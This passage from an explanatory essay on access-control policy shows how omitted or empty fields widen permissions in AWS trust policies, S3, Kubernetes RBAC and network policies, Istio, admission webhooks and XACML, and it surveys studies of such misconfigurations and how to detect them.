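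Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023) describes a search that found more than 500 roles in over 275 AWS accounts. Datadog obtained credentials for "a number of" them but did not publish a count. Tafani-Dereeper, the researcher behind the work, later put the number at dozens in *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (2024). *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, by Rijal, Nipper and Emek, describes how a team at the dating company Tinder expected to find one or two vulnerable roles, and found several organizations with the problem within hours. The most common fault was a missing subject test, and some of the roles belonged to AWS itself, but the report gives no total.

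These searches covered only roles whose identifiers appeared in public code, and some roles may have turned up in more than one search. The rate among private repositories could differ. The roles were usable, since the researchers obtained working credentials. It is less clear whether criminals used them. Scott Piper of the security company Wiz set up a decoy role with the same flaw, and Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* reports that nobody had attacked it by the time of publication.

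Not every breach of this kind can be blamed on a missing condition. In 2026, Google Cloud described a later attack in which the attackers used a company's trust in GitHub tokens to gain full administrator rights on AWS in under 72 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*, they had stolen a GitHub access token and then found a role with too many permissions. A subject condition may not stop an attacker who can already work inside the trusted repository.

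### How the condition went missing

Some administrators never wrote a condition on the GitHub repository. AWS's setup wizard had no field for one, so the trust policy checked only the audience unless the administrator edited it by hand. Datadog also found unofficial guides that recommended insecure policies.

Other administrators did write it and then lost it. Datadog was able to use a role that belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service, which had defined its trust policy in Terraform, a language for describing cloud systems. The source file tested both the subject and the audience, but it put each test under its own `StringEquals` heading:

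```hcl
"StringEquals" : { "...:sub" : ["repo:alphagov/..."] },
"StringEquals" : { "...:aud" : "..." }
```

When a Terraform object has two entries with the same name, the second replaces the first. Terraform therefore dropped the subject test without an error before the policy reached AWS. A reviewer reading the source would have seen a correct restriction that was missing from the effective policy.

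The role could read and change every repository in the account's AWS code store. Datadog confirmed that the role could read copies of private GitHub repositories. The agency fixed the policy within 26 hours and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. It said the copies were only backups, so an attacker could not have immediately changed its live applications, but malicious code might have reached them if staff had restored from the backup. Piper found the same duplicate heading in a popular tutorial, whose author corrected it.

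### What AWS changed

AWS emailed affected customers on August 18, 2023, and added a GitHub option to the wizard that asks for the repository. From September 6, it refused to create new GitHub trust policies without the subject condition. Datadog's page dates the restriction to June 2025, but Tafani-Dereeper showed the error message as early as April 2024.

The rule now applies to other services too. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists 17 providers, including GitLab, Terraform Cloud and Vercel, that use the same address for many customers. If a trust policy for one of them lacks the required test, IAM rejects the policy with an error. IAM does not check existing policies until somebody modifies them, so an old role can stay open for years. Check Point's safer firewall defaults had the same weakness, because upgrades kept the old settings.

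AWS can require a test on the subject, but it can't ensure that the test is narrow enough. Tafani-Dereeper shows an error message in which AWS rejects a subject pattern that matches everything. A pattern such as `repo:example-shop*` is narrower, but it also matches an attacker's new organization called `example-shop-2`. Rezonate found this mistake in one of 20 randomly sampled organizations. Even an exact name can become unsafe. Astrix Security points out that when a GitHub organization changes its name, the old name eventually becomes available to others, and whoever takes it could create tokens with the trusted subject.

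The necessary test also varies between services. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* compares more than 20 of them. Most need a test on the subject, some need one on the audience, and Microsoft Defender needs one on the session name. The deployment service env0 uses an audience that looks like a random customer code but is the same for every customer. Requiring a subject condition in every trust policy would reject some safe policies, while requiring just any condition would accept some open ones. In February 2026, AWS made more of the information in tokens from GitHub, Google, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud available for conditions, so administrators can write narrower policies but don't have to (AWS, 2026).

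### When AWS's own tool removed the condition

AWS Amplify, a service for building web and mobile apps, automatically made a similar mistake. It creates two roles for each app, one for signed-in users and one for users who haven't signed in. When a developer adds a sign-in feature, Amplify lets Amazon Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, use the roles on behalf of that app's users. A condition identifies the app's pool of users.

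Datadog's *Amplified exposure* (2024) found that if the developer later removed the sign-in feature, Amplify deleted the condition but left the effect as Allow. Anybody could then create their own Cognito pool, get a token from it and use the role. Developers had often removed the feature because they were moving to another sign-in system, so they had no reason to expect removing it to expose anything. The roles also kept their permissions, which in some cases included full access to stored files.

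The fault lasted from August 2019 to January 2024. An earlier version of Amplify, from July 2018 to August 2019, created roles that were open from the start. Their condition checked that the user had signed in but not which pool they had signed in to, so an attacker could pass it by signing in to their own pool. An empty condition had the same effect as a missing one.

AWS fixed Amplify's command-line tool on the day of Datadog's report so that it stopped creating open roles. It then changed the service that issues credentials so that outsiders could no longer use the existing open roles. The second change protected even customers who never updated anything, whereas the GitHub rule left old roles open. The decision was probably easier with Cognito, because AWS knows which account owns each pool but has no comparable record of which GitHub repositories a company trusts.

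### Public S3 buckets and the 2023 defaults

S3 is AWS's file storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but an administrator can open one to the public with a policy or an older kind of permission called an access control list. In 2018, AWS added a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides both. At first, a bucket created by a script or command did not have this protection unless somebody turned it on.

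In April 2023, AWS began turning on S3 Block Public Access and disabling access control lists by default for all new buckets. If a script creates a bucket without specifying the Block Public Access setting, the bucket now blocks public access. To make a new bucket public, an administrator has to remove the block and then grant access, so a single careless grant no longer exposes the bucket.

Datadog's later surveys suggest that the change spread gradually. The share of buckets with a public access block rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, while the share that was public stayed at about 1.5%. The new default didn't alter existing buckets, and some public buckets hold websites or open data that their owners want people to see, so the steady public share doesn't mean that the default failed. The figures also don't show how much of the change came from the default and how much from growing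 awareness of the problem.

### What automated analysis can detect

AWS can check a policy without waiting for somebody to misuse it. Its analysis engine Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues at AWS described in 2018, translates policies into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a request that one policy allows and another does not. If P is the policy under examination and Q is a reference policy that represents the most anybody should be able to do, the question is whether

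∃r : P(r) ∧ ¬Q(r)

where r is any possible request. If the solver proves that no such r exists, P is at most as permissive as Q. This covers every possible request, whereas a test suite covers only the ones that somebody thought of.

Suppose Q allows the shop's deployment role only to tokens from `example-shop`, and P lacks the subject condition. The solver can find a token from another organization that satisfies P and violates Q. In the tag example, it can find the request with no `aws:TagKeys`, as long as the formula represents both whether a key is present and what it contains.

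Most customers use this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer. It reports resources that can be reached from outside the account or organization the customer has chosen to trust. It also checks policies for known mistakes. Even before the 2023 changes, it warned administrators who edited a GitHub trust policy in the AWS console without restricting the repository. Someone who deployed the policy with Terraform would not have seen that warning. For CloudFormation, AWS's own language for describing cloud systems, AWS offers a command-line tool that runs the checks on a template before deployment.

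None of these tools can determine from the policy alone whether an omission was deliberate. A public bucket that hosts the shop's website can have the same policy as one that exposes its customer records. A trust policy whose author forgot the subject condition is identical to one whose author wanted to admit every repository. AWS can reasonably block such policies for GitHub because authors forget the condition much more often than they intend to admit every repository, but that is a judgment about customers and does not follow from the policy logic.

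Terraform dropped the subject test from the UK government's policy before Access Analyzer would have received the policy, so Access Analyzer could have reported that the test was missing but not that somebody had written one. A check of the source file for duplicate headings could have found the cause. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, released rules for such a check after Piper contacted it.

Customers can supply some of the missing information by archiving Access Analyzer findings when the access is intentional. The shop could archive the finding for its website and still receive an alert if its customer records became public.

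## Omitted and empty fields in Kubernetes RBAC and network policies

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each program runs in a container, an isolated package with the files it needs. Administrators write YAML files called manifests to describe what should run and who may change it, then send them to a central program called the API server.

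Two kinds of manifest work as policies. Role-based access control (RBAC) determines who can read or change objects through the API server, and network policies determine which programs can connect to each other. Neither has deny rules, so leaving out a grant permits less. But the grants contain optional restrictions, and for several of these a missing or empty list means "everything".

### RBAC rules with missing or empty lists

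An RBAC role is a list of rules, and a separate object called a binding gives the role to people or programs. A role can cover the whole cluster or one namespace, a named section of the cluster. Permissions are "purely additive", according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, so a role without rules permits nothing.

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs in a namespace called `shop` and needs one password, which Kubernetes stores in an object called a secret:

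```yaml
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: refund-agent
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["secrets"]
  resourceNames: ["payments-key"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Without the `resourceNames` line, the agent could read every secret in the namespace, including any added later. Writing `resourceNames: []` has the same effect. Kubernetes' *PolicyRule*, the reference page for these rules, describes the field as an optional list of permitted names and says that an empty set allows everything. Deleting the only name on the list therefore lets the agent read all the shop's secrets.

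The other lists in the rule are safer, because the API server refuses to store a rule for objects without them:

| Field | Missing or empty list | How to write "all" |
|---|---|---|
| `apiGroups` | Rejected | `"*"` |
| `resources` | Rejected | `"*"` |
| `verbs` | Rejected | `"*"` |
| `resourceNames` | Every name | Leave the list out or empty |

In `apiGroups`, the empty string `""` is the name of the core group, which contains basic object types such as secrets and pods (a pod is one or more containers that run together). The list `[""]` therefore permits one group, unlike the empty list `[]`, which names none.

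Other software has confused the empty string with an empty list. Red Hat's *Create Policy form blocking valid Role values* reports that a form for writing policies flagged `""` as an invalid group, which the company corrected. The documentation for Aspire, a toolkit for building and deploying applications, says that an empty or null list of groups covers every group. A developer who relied on that should get an error from the API server instead of a role that covers every group.

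Requiring these lists can also catch mistakes made by other programs. In *Error in 2.7 while creating cluster role*, Koski describes using Juju, a deployment tool, to create a role with two rules. The second rule covered web paths on the API server, so it needed no group or resource. The API server rejected it for lacking both, which suggests that Juju had dropped the list of paths. If a missing group and resource had meant "all", the same fault could have made the rule apply to every object in the cluster.

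The wildcard `"*"` covers future additions as well as what exists today, so a role with a wildcard in `resources` automatically includes any new type of object added to Kubernetes. Omitting `resourceNames` likewise covers objects of any name, including ones created later, but a reviewer who searches the file for asterisks won't find the omission.

RBAC also has no explicit way to permit every name. It compares each entry in `resourceNames` with the object's name exactly, so `"*"` matches nothing. But `"*"` does mean every name in *ResourceRule*, a related Kubernetes type used to report what a user is allowed to do. An author who wants a role to permit every name has to omit the list or leave it empty, and a reader can't tell whether that was deliberate.

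Administrators make some of these omissions because RBAC matches resource names exactly. When Kubernetes replaces a pod, the replacement often has a new random name, so a role that lists the old name doesn't cover it. An administrator who wants to permit access to any of the refund agent's pods can't use a name pattern, and may instead omit the names and permit access to every pod in the namespace.

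When a request omits information, RBAC is stricter than the restriction in the AWS tag example, which a request that named no tags passed. If a role permits listing only the secret `payments-key`, the API server refuses any list request that doesn't specify that name.

### Network policies, field by field

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a namespace with no policies allows all traffic to and from its pods. Once a policy selects a pod for incoming traffic, the pod can receive only connections that a policy allows and connections from the machine it runs on.

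This policy lets only the refund agent connect to the order database:

```yaml
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: orders-db
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: orders-db}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: refund-agent}
    ports:
    - port: 5432
```

The first `podSelector` picks the pods the policy protects by the labels administrators attach to them. `Ingress` means incoming traffic, and each rule under `ingress` lists permitted sources and ports. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the policy, assuming no other policy selects the database.

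| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No policy at all | Anyone can connect to the database on any port |
| First `podSelector` missing or `{}` | The policy applies to every pod in the namespace |
| `ingress` missing | No one can connect |
| `ingress: []` | No one can connect |
| `ingress: [{}]`, a list holding one empty rule | Anyone can connect on any port |
| `from` missing or `[]` | Anyone can connect on port 5432 |
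| `ports` missing or `[]` | The refund agent can connect on any port |
| `from` contains only `podSelector: {}` | Every pod in the namespace can connect on port 5432 |
| `from` contains only `namespaceSelector: {}` | Every pod in the cluster can connect on port 5432 |

"Anyone" here means any source that can reach the database over the network. The two most easily confused versions differ by a pair of braces:

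```yaml
ingress: []    # no one can connect
```

```yaml
ingress:
- {}           # anyone can connect
```

The rules in a network policy's `ingress` list allow traffic, so an empty list allows none. The fields inside a rule limit which traffic it allows, so a rule with no fields allows all inbound traffic.

Kubernetes also lets every source match when `from` is empty. This is an exception to the rule that a source must match at least one entry in the list, which would make an empty list admit nobody. If an administrator removes the last source from `from`, the port opens to anyone, whereas removing the last rule from `ingress` closes the database completely.

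The same reversal happens with whole policies. Let P be the set of policies that select a pod for incoming traffic, A(π) the connections that policy π allows, and U all possible connections. Leaving aside the exception for the pod's own machine, the permitted connections are

U if P is empty, and otherwise ⋃ A(π) over every π in P

The first policy applied to a pod blocks most of its connections, and each later policy can only allow some of them again. Deleting one of two policies therefore narrows access or leaves it unchanged, but deleting the last one opens the pod to all traffic. A single policy with an empty rule also opens the pod, whatever the other policies contain.

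An omitted `policyTypes` can reverse the author's intention. Suppose the shop wants to stop the refund agent from opening any outgoing connections, so that it can't leak customer data:

```yaml
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: refund-agent}
  egress: []
```

`Egress` means outgoing traffic. A policy without `policyTypes` always covers incoming traffic, but it covers outgoing traffic only if it contains at least one egress rule. This one contains none, so it blocks all connections to the agent and lets the agent connect to anything. Adding `policyTypes: [Egress]` gives the intended result, but it also blocks DNS, so an agent that looks up other services by name may stop working until somebody adds a rule allowing DNS.

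According to the Kubernetes reference for network policies, a missing port number matches every port, but a missing protocol means TCP. An administrator who permits `port: 53` for DNS without naming a protocol therefore permits only TCP, while most DNS lookups use UDP. This omission blocks too much, and somebody will probably notice.

A misspelled field can be harder to notice. If the database policy has `form` in place of `from`, the API server may drop the unknown field and save a rule that admits anyone on port 5432. Before version 1.23, the API server did this by default without a warning. It now drops the field and returns a warning by default, but a client can have it reject the request instead. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, does this by default, so the risk now comes mainly from other programs that send policies and ignore the warnings. The same settings apply to duplicate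 fields. Without strict checking, the API server keeps only the last copy, much as Terraform did with the UK government's trust policy.

A correct network policy can also have no effect, because Kubernetes leaves enforcement to a network plugin. If the cluster's plugin doesn't support network policies, the API server stores the policy but nothing enforces it. Even with a plugin that supports them, a pod can start unprotected if it is created before the plugin has processed a new policy.

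### Null and empty selectors

The braces in `podSelector: {}` are an empty label selector. Kubernetes' *LabelSelector* gives the general rule that an empty selector matches all objects and a null one matches none. An object must meet every requirement in a selector, and an empty selector has no requirements, so every object matches. A null selector means there is no selector to match.

Software that treats `{}` and null as interchangeable can therefore turn "all" into "none" or the reverse. Individual fields can override the general rule that a null selector selects nothing. A network policy's own `podSelector` defaults to an empty selector when it is missing, so the policy applies to every pod in its namespace. An older edition of *Network Policies* relied on this default in its recommended policy for blocking all traffic, which left `podSelector:` blank and therefore null. Under the general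 rule, that policy would have selected no pods and blocked no traffic.

Within a `from` entry, a missing selector has yet another meaning. If `namespaceSelector` is missing, the entry covers only the policy's own namespace. If it is present but empty, it covers every namespace. If `podSelector` is missing, the entry covers every pod in the namespaces that `namespaceSelector` picks. One extra dash can bring these defaults into play:

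```yaml
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels: {team: payments}
    podSelector:
      matchLabels: {app: refund-agent}
```

This entry admits refund agents in the payments team's namespaces. Adding a dash before `podSelector` splits it into two entries, each without the other's selector. The first admits every pod in the payments team's namespaces, and the second admits refund agents in the database's own namespace. The Kubernetes documentation recommends using `kubectl describe` to check how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy.

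The meaning of an empty selector has also changed between versions. A PodDisruptionBudget limits how many pods Kubernetes can shut down at once during maintenance. An empty selector protected no pods in the beta version, but protects every pod in the namespace in version 1. A missing selector protects no pods in either version.

In Kubernetes' draft specification for a newer network policy API, an entry may look empty to a plugin that is older than the policy, because the entry uses a kind of selector the plugin doesn't know. If the plugin recognizes none of the fields in an entry, it must assume that there is an unknown option and fail closed, rather than treat the entry as having no restrictions.

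### Istio's empty rules

Istio is an add-on that places a proxy in front of each program and checks details that network policies can't, such as web paths and the caller's identity. Its AuthorizationPolicy treats omissions much as a network policy does. Istio allows every request if there is no policy. A policy with `spec: {}` has no rules for a request to match, so Istio refuses every request to the namespace. A policy with `rules: [{}]` has one empty rule, which matches every request, so Istio allows them all. A missing `from` inside a rule means any source.

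The main difference is Istio's `action` field, which can turn the rules into prohibitions. If the action is DENY, an empty list of rules blocks nothing and one empty rule blocks everything. The default action is ALLOW, so omitting the field can also reverse a policy. An administrator who writes a rule to block the contractor but forgets `action: DENY` has allowed the contractor instead. If there are no other ALLOW policies, Istio also blocks everyone else. The shop would soon notice that its customers couldn't get in, but it might not notice that the contractor still had access.

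### Admission webhooks and failurePolicy

RBAC can allow a user to create network policies, but it can't require those policies to contain a `from` list, because it does not inspect the contents of submitted objects. *KubeFence* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of RBAC, since a user with permission to create an object can use all of its features, including dangerous ones.

Administrators can add such checks with an admission webhook. After RBAC permits a change, the API server sends the proposed object to another program, which accepts or rejects it before the server stores it. Some webhooks can also modify the object. The shop could use one to reject any network policy that has a rule without sources, and any role that grants read access to secrets without naming them.

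The webhook's `failurePolicy` field sets what the API server does if that program crashes, times out or can't be reached. `Fail` rejects the change, while `Ignore` treats it as allowed by that webhook, which means the webhook fails open. The setting doesn't affect normal replies, so even under `Ignore`, the API server rejects the change if the program replies with a rejection.

In the beta version of the webhook API, `v1beta1`, a missing `failurePolicy` meant `Ignore`. In `v1`, which arrived with Kubernetes 1.16 in 2019, it means `Fail`. Until Kubernetes 1.22 removed the beta version in 2021, two manifests that both omitted the field could behave in opposite ways during an outage if they used different API versions. Webhooks that had already received `Ignore` by default kept it, because the API server stores default values with the object. Upgraded Check Point firewalls likewise kept their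 old insecure settings.

Failing closed can prevent a webhook from recovering. Suppose the shop's webhook checks every new pod and runs in a pod. If that pod stops, the API server can't create a replacement, because it can't reach the webhook to approve one. Administrators commonly avoid this by exempting the webhook's namespace from the check, but then anybody who can create pods in that namespace can avoid the check too. A webhook also examines only requests that reach it, so a role that already permits access to every secret stays in force until somebody tries to change it.

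### What studies of Kubernetes manifests have counted

Several research teams have counted insecure settings in public Kubernetes projects. Their totals include both restrictions that were left out and dangerous settings that someone wrote explicitly. As with firewalls, safer defaults can fix only the omissions.

*Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, by Rahman, Shamim and colleagues, separates them best. Two researchers first read 1,796 manifests from 38 repositories and sorted the security problems into 11 categories. One initially found only six of the categories because they didn't know about the settings behind the other five, such as one that lets a container share its host machine's network. The team then built a program to search for all 11 in 2,039 manifests from 92 repositories on GitHub and GitLab, downloaded in November 2021.

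It found 1,051 problems. At least one appeared in 15.7% of the GitHub manifests and 20.2% of the GitLab ones. Grouping the categories by how they arise gives this breakdown:

| Problem | Count | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on memory or processor use | 80 | Omission |
| No `securityContext`, the settings that limit what a container can do | 83 | Omission |
| Dangerous container settings, such as full privileges or access to the host's network | 57 | Explicit choice |
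| Usernames, passwords or tokens written in the manifest | 219 | Explicit choice |
| Unencrypted HTTP | 612 | Explicit choice |

Omissions account for 163 problems, or about 16% of the total. Most of the rest are unencrypted connections and exposed credentials, which have little to do with permissions. Among the 220 problems that concern a container's limits and privileges, omissions outnumber explicit choices by almost three to one.

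The true ratio may be higher. The program found three cases where a manifest sets `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to true, which lets a process gain more privileges than its parent. Kubernetes also allows this when the setting is missing, but the program counts those cases only if the whole `securityContext` is missing. However, a container without a `securityContext` may still be protected, because an administrator can apply similar limits to a whole pod or cluster.

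*KubeCap* (2026) counted projects instead of individual problems, and omissions look much more common by that measure. Of 150 open-source projects that define containers, 53% set a `securityContext` somewhere. Only 25% specified Linux capabilities, which divide an administrator's power over a machine into separate privileges, and 19% followed the recommended practice of removing all capabilities as a starting point. Most projects therefore accepted the default set, which is usually broader than a program needs. These percentages aren't comparable with the manifest study's, because many manifests define no container and so have nowhere to set a `securityContext`.

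Neither study covers RBAC. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the code of 108 third-party Kubernetes applications to find which permissions each pod used, and compared these with the permissions its configuration requested. It found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods across 50 of the applications. About 95% of its tool's reports were correct, and nine of the flaws received official vulnerability numbers. An attacker who took over one such pod could use its extra permissions to seize the machines that run the cluster or steal data from other pods.

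A permission can be excessive because a rule includes an unnecessary verb or a wildcard, or because it omits `resourceNames`. The total of 106 pods counts all of these cases together. It shows that excessive permissions are common in applications that many companies install, but not how many of those permissions a different default for `resourceNames` would prevent.

The evidence on network policies has a similar gap. *Inside Job* (2025) examined 287 open-source applications from six organizations and found 634 network misconfigurations, but that total includes several types of fault and is not a count of missing network policies. The study looked for faults that help an attacker already inside the cluster move from one program to another. A missing network policy makes this easier because pods accept all connections without one. Existing tools could not detect most of the misconfigurations,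 and more than thirty applications have since received fixes.

How often a misconfiguration occurs is also a poor guide to its severity. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) rated problems by severity and found that most had limited effects, but a very small group could compromise a whole cluster. These included roles with excessive permissions, which can be deliberate or accidental, and permissions not confined to a namespace.

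## Missing attributes in XACML and Rego

AWS and Kubernetes define in advance most of the information a request can contain. General policy languages such as XACML and Rego can govern any program, from a hospital's records system to the shop's refund agent, so their users choose the attributes (named facts about a request, such as the customer's account status) and arrange for something to supply them. XACML has a special result for requests the policy engine can't decide. In Rego, an expression that depends on missing information has no value. In both languages, an administrator can write a prohibition that stops working when an attribute is missing.

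### XACML's four results

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard from the industry body OASIS. It separates the policy engine from the enforcement point, the program that asks for a decision and then allows or blocks the action. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four results and three kinds of enforcement point:

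| Result | Typical cause | Deny-biased | Permit-biased | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | A rule permits the action | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | A rule prohibits it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| NotApplicable | No rule applies | Refuse | Allow | Not specified |
| Indeterminate | Evaluation failed, or a required attribute is missing | Refuse | Allow | Not specified |

When a result is Indeterminate, a deny-biased enforcement point denies access and a permit-biased one allows it. Two programs with base enforcement points can handle an Indeterminate result in opposite ways and both comply with the standard. OASIS's draft of version 4.0 keeps the same four results.

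The 2017 text is inconsistent about this. Its advisory section on security says an enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit Permit, but the binding section defines a permit-biased enforcement point, which allows access unless there is an explicit Deny.

OASIS strongly recommends adding a policy that turns NotApplicable into Deny. Many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, which is risky because a web address can be written in several ways. If a rule blocks `/admin` and a client requests `/%61dmin`, which means the same address, a simple text comparison finds no match and the server lets the request through.

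A decision can also include obligations, which are tasks the enforcement point must carry out, such as writing a log entry. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access if it can't carry out an obligation attached to a Permit. Read literally, the standard requires a permit-biased enforcement point to allow access if it can't carry out an obligation attached to a Deny, so a broken logging system could let a prohibited request through.

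### One request, two outcomes

An XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and can have a target and a condition that limit when it applies. An empty target matches every request, and a missing condition counts as true. A rule with neither a target nor a condition therefore applies its effect to every request, much like the empty rule in a Kubernetes network policy.

When a rule refers to an attribute, the engine gathers the attribute's values into a collection called a bag. If it finds none, the result depends on the rule's `MustBePresent` flag. When the flag is false, the standard's default, the engine returns an empty bag, and comparing an empty bag with any value in a target returns false. When the flag is true, the engine returns Indeterminate. The date and time are exceptions because the engine's supporting software must always supply them.

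Suppose the shop wants to allow refunds except to frozen accounts. In simplified notation, since real XACML is lengthy XML, the policy is:

```text
combine with: deny-overrides
frozen-account:  Deny    if account-status = "frozen"
refunds:         Permit  if tool = "issue_refund"
```

The agent asks to refund 900 dollars to a frozen account, but the accounts database is down and the request has no account status.

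If `MustBePresent` is false, the comparison in `frozen-account` is false and the rule is NotApplicable. The `refunds` rule returns Permit. Under deny-overrides, one Permit and no Deny produce Permit, so the money is paid out. The enforcement point's bias makes no difference, because the engine returned a definite decision.

If `MustBePresent` is true, the comparison is Indeterminate, which makes the `frozen-account` rule Indeterminate too. The engine records that this rule could have returned Deny but not Permit. Because a Deny would have overridden the Permit from `refunds`, the overall result is Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses the refund, while a permit-biased one allows it.

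The flag only matters when the missing attribute could change the rule's result. If `frozen-account` also required the tool to be `issue_refund`, a call to `lookup_order` would fail that test and the rule would be NotApplicable, whether or not the account status was known.

An Indeterminate result can list the missing attributes, so the enforcement point can look them up and try again. The engine must not list an attribute that the original request supplied, which prevents an endless exchange. It may withhold the list for security reasons, since the names could help an attacker work out what the policy tests.

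### Combining algorithms can hide the error

A combining algorithm turns the results of several rules into one. The table shows the shop's policy under five of XACML's algorithms, with `frozen-account` listed first:

| Algorithm | Status is `frozen` | Missing, flag false | Missing, flag true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
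| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Permit-unless-deny is the most dangerous of these when the status is missing. It returns Permit whenever no rule returns Deny, so it discards the Indeterminate result that `MustBePresent` was meant to produce. A test with a frozen account would still pass, because refunds are blocked when the status is present and set to frozen.

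Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit is enough to allow a request. Using it to combine the shop's two rules would never block a frozen account, because `refunds` permits every refund. It works better at the top level, where OASIS recommends it. The shop can keep deny-overrides for the two rules and place the whole policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit. When the attribute is missing, the inner policy returns Indeterminate, the outer set turns that into Deny, and even a permit-biased enforcement point refuses the refund. This works only if `MustBePresent` is true. If it is false, the inner policy returns Permit, and so does the outer set.

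OASIS discusses a similar case, a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. Information about the risk may be missing because a server is down or because the person has used privacy controls to suppress it. OASIS advises against rules like this where possible, but keeps them in the language because they can be very efficient. The shop could instead permit refunds only when the status is `active`, so that a missing status removes the permission instead of the prohibition.

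### Hiding an attribute to gain access

*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) introduced the term "attribute-hiding attack" for withholding information to get a more favorable decision. In its example, company A lets its workers read a confidential file unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. If someone who works for both hides the job at B, the request lists only A and the engine allows it.

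`MustBePresent` does not prevent this attack. The request still has an employer attribute, so the engine has no sign that a value is missing.

*PTaCL* presents a policy language of the same name, which Crampton and Morisset designed to study the problem. In PTaCL, a target evaluates to 1 if it matches the request, 0 if the attribute is present but doesn't match, and ⊥ if the attribute is missing. If a rule's target is ⊥, the engine returns both the rule's own decision and "not applicable". Policies therefore return a set of decisions, and the engine should allow the action only if the set is exactly {allow}.

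A target is monotonic if, for every request q and every smaller request q′ ⊆ q,

t(q′) ∈ {⊥, t(q)}

Withholding information can make a monotonic target unknown, but it can't turn a match into a mismatch. Crampton and Morisset prove that if every target in a policy p is monotonic, then

p(q) ⊆ p(q′)

so a request with less information has at least as many possible decisions. Suppose the smaller request returns {allow}. The full request's set must fit inside {allow} and can't be empty, so it is also {allow}. Anyone who gets access by hiding an attribute would have got it anyway.

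This rules out setting `MustBePresent` to false. For a frozen account, the target of `frozen-account` is 1. Hiding the status changes it to 0, but monotonicity allows only ⊥ or 1. PTaCL's `opt` operator makes an attribute optional in much the same way and also breaks monotonicity.

The employer example breaks it too, because removing B from the list changes the target from 1 to 0. One of Crampton and Morisset's two remedies is to assume that the source of the attributes provides either all the employers or none. They concede that this may not hold when the company has little control over the source.

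The other remedy limits how a policy can combine its rules, which guarantees that if a partial request is allowed, the full one would be too. Under this limit, "not applicable" combined with "allow" gives "not applicable", which the policy then turns into a denial. The `frozen-account` rule is not applicable to a customer in good standing, so the shop would have to rewrite the rule or refuse that customer's refund as well. XACML's usual combining algorithms do not meet this limit, so policies that use them have to rely on the assumption that the lists are complete.

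*PTaCL*'s monotonicity is closely related to what Tschantz and Krishnamurthi called safety. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) credits them with showing that XACML 2.0 lacks this property, and argues that a similar language could have it if requests followed certain restrictions. Administrators can also check individual policies. In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) describe a tool that searches a policy first for an attribute-hiding attack and then for a proof that none exists. They illustrate it with only two simple policies.

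### Trying every possible completion

An engine could instead work out what would happen if the missing information were filled in. Crampton, Morisset and Zannone (2015), in *On missing attributes in access control*, show that the results of XACML and PTaCL don't always match the outcomes that are actually possible. They propose evaluating every completion of the request, meaning every request that adds possible values to it. If B(q) is the decision on q when the engine takes the request at face value, the result is the set

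E(q) = {B(q′) : q ⊆ q′ and q′ is possible}

For example, the shop might have two rules for refunds, both with `MustBePresent` set to true:

```text
members:      Permit  if member = "yes"
non-members:  Permit  if member = "no" and amount ≤ 1000
```

Suppose the membership database is down, and every customer is known to be either a member or not.

| Refund | XACML's result | If a member | If not a member | Set of decisions |
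|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 dollars | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | {Permit} |
| 2,000 dollars | Indeterminate | Permit | NotApplicable | {Permit, NotApplicable} |

XACML returns Indeterminate for the 900-dollar refund because it evaluates each rule separately and can't decide either one. Evaluating the whole policy once as if the customer is a member and once as if they aren't gives Permit both times, so the shop can safely pay without knowing which is true. The larger refund depends on membership, so it has to wait until the shop knows. A deny-biased XACML enforcement point would refuse both refunds.

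Trying completions also exposes the attack on company A. The request lists A, and one completion adds B, so the set of decisions is {allow, deny} and the engine refuses. It also refuses an honest employee who works only for A, because it can't tell the two requests apart. The engine can admit that employee only if the request includes the fact that B is not an employer and somebody trustworthy confirms it. Crampton, Morisset and Zannone allow for this with negative attribute values, which resemble the explicit reading that Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe.

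The number of completions can also grow quickly, with up to 2²⁰, or about a million, for 20 possible extra values. The engine has to exclude impossible completions, such as one where a customer is both a member and a non-member, or it will refuse requests because of situations that can't occur.

Crampton, Morisset and Zannone extend the method to probabilities. If 1% of accounts are frozen, a refund for an account whose status is unknown has a 99% chance of being permitted. *Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* takes a related approach, using known attributes to make decisions about missing ones. Probabilities are reasonable when a database fails at random but misleading when somebody hides an attribute on purpose, because people with frozen accounts have more reason than others to hide their status.

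### Undefined values in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. A Rego rule gives a name a value if every expression in the rule's body succeeds. Otherwise, the name is undefined unless another rule or a default gives it a value.

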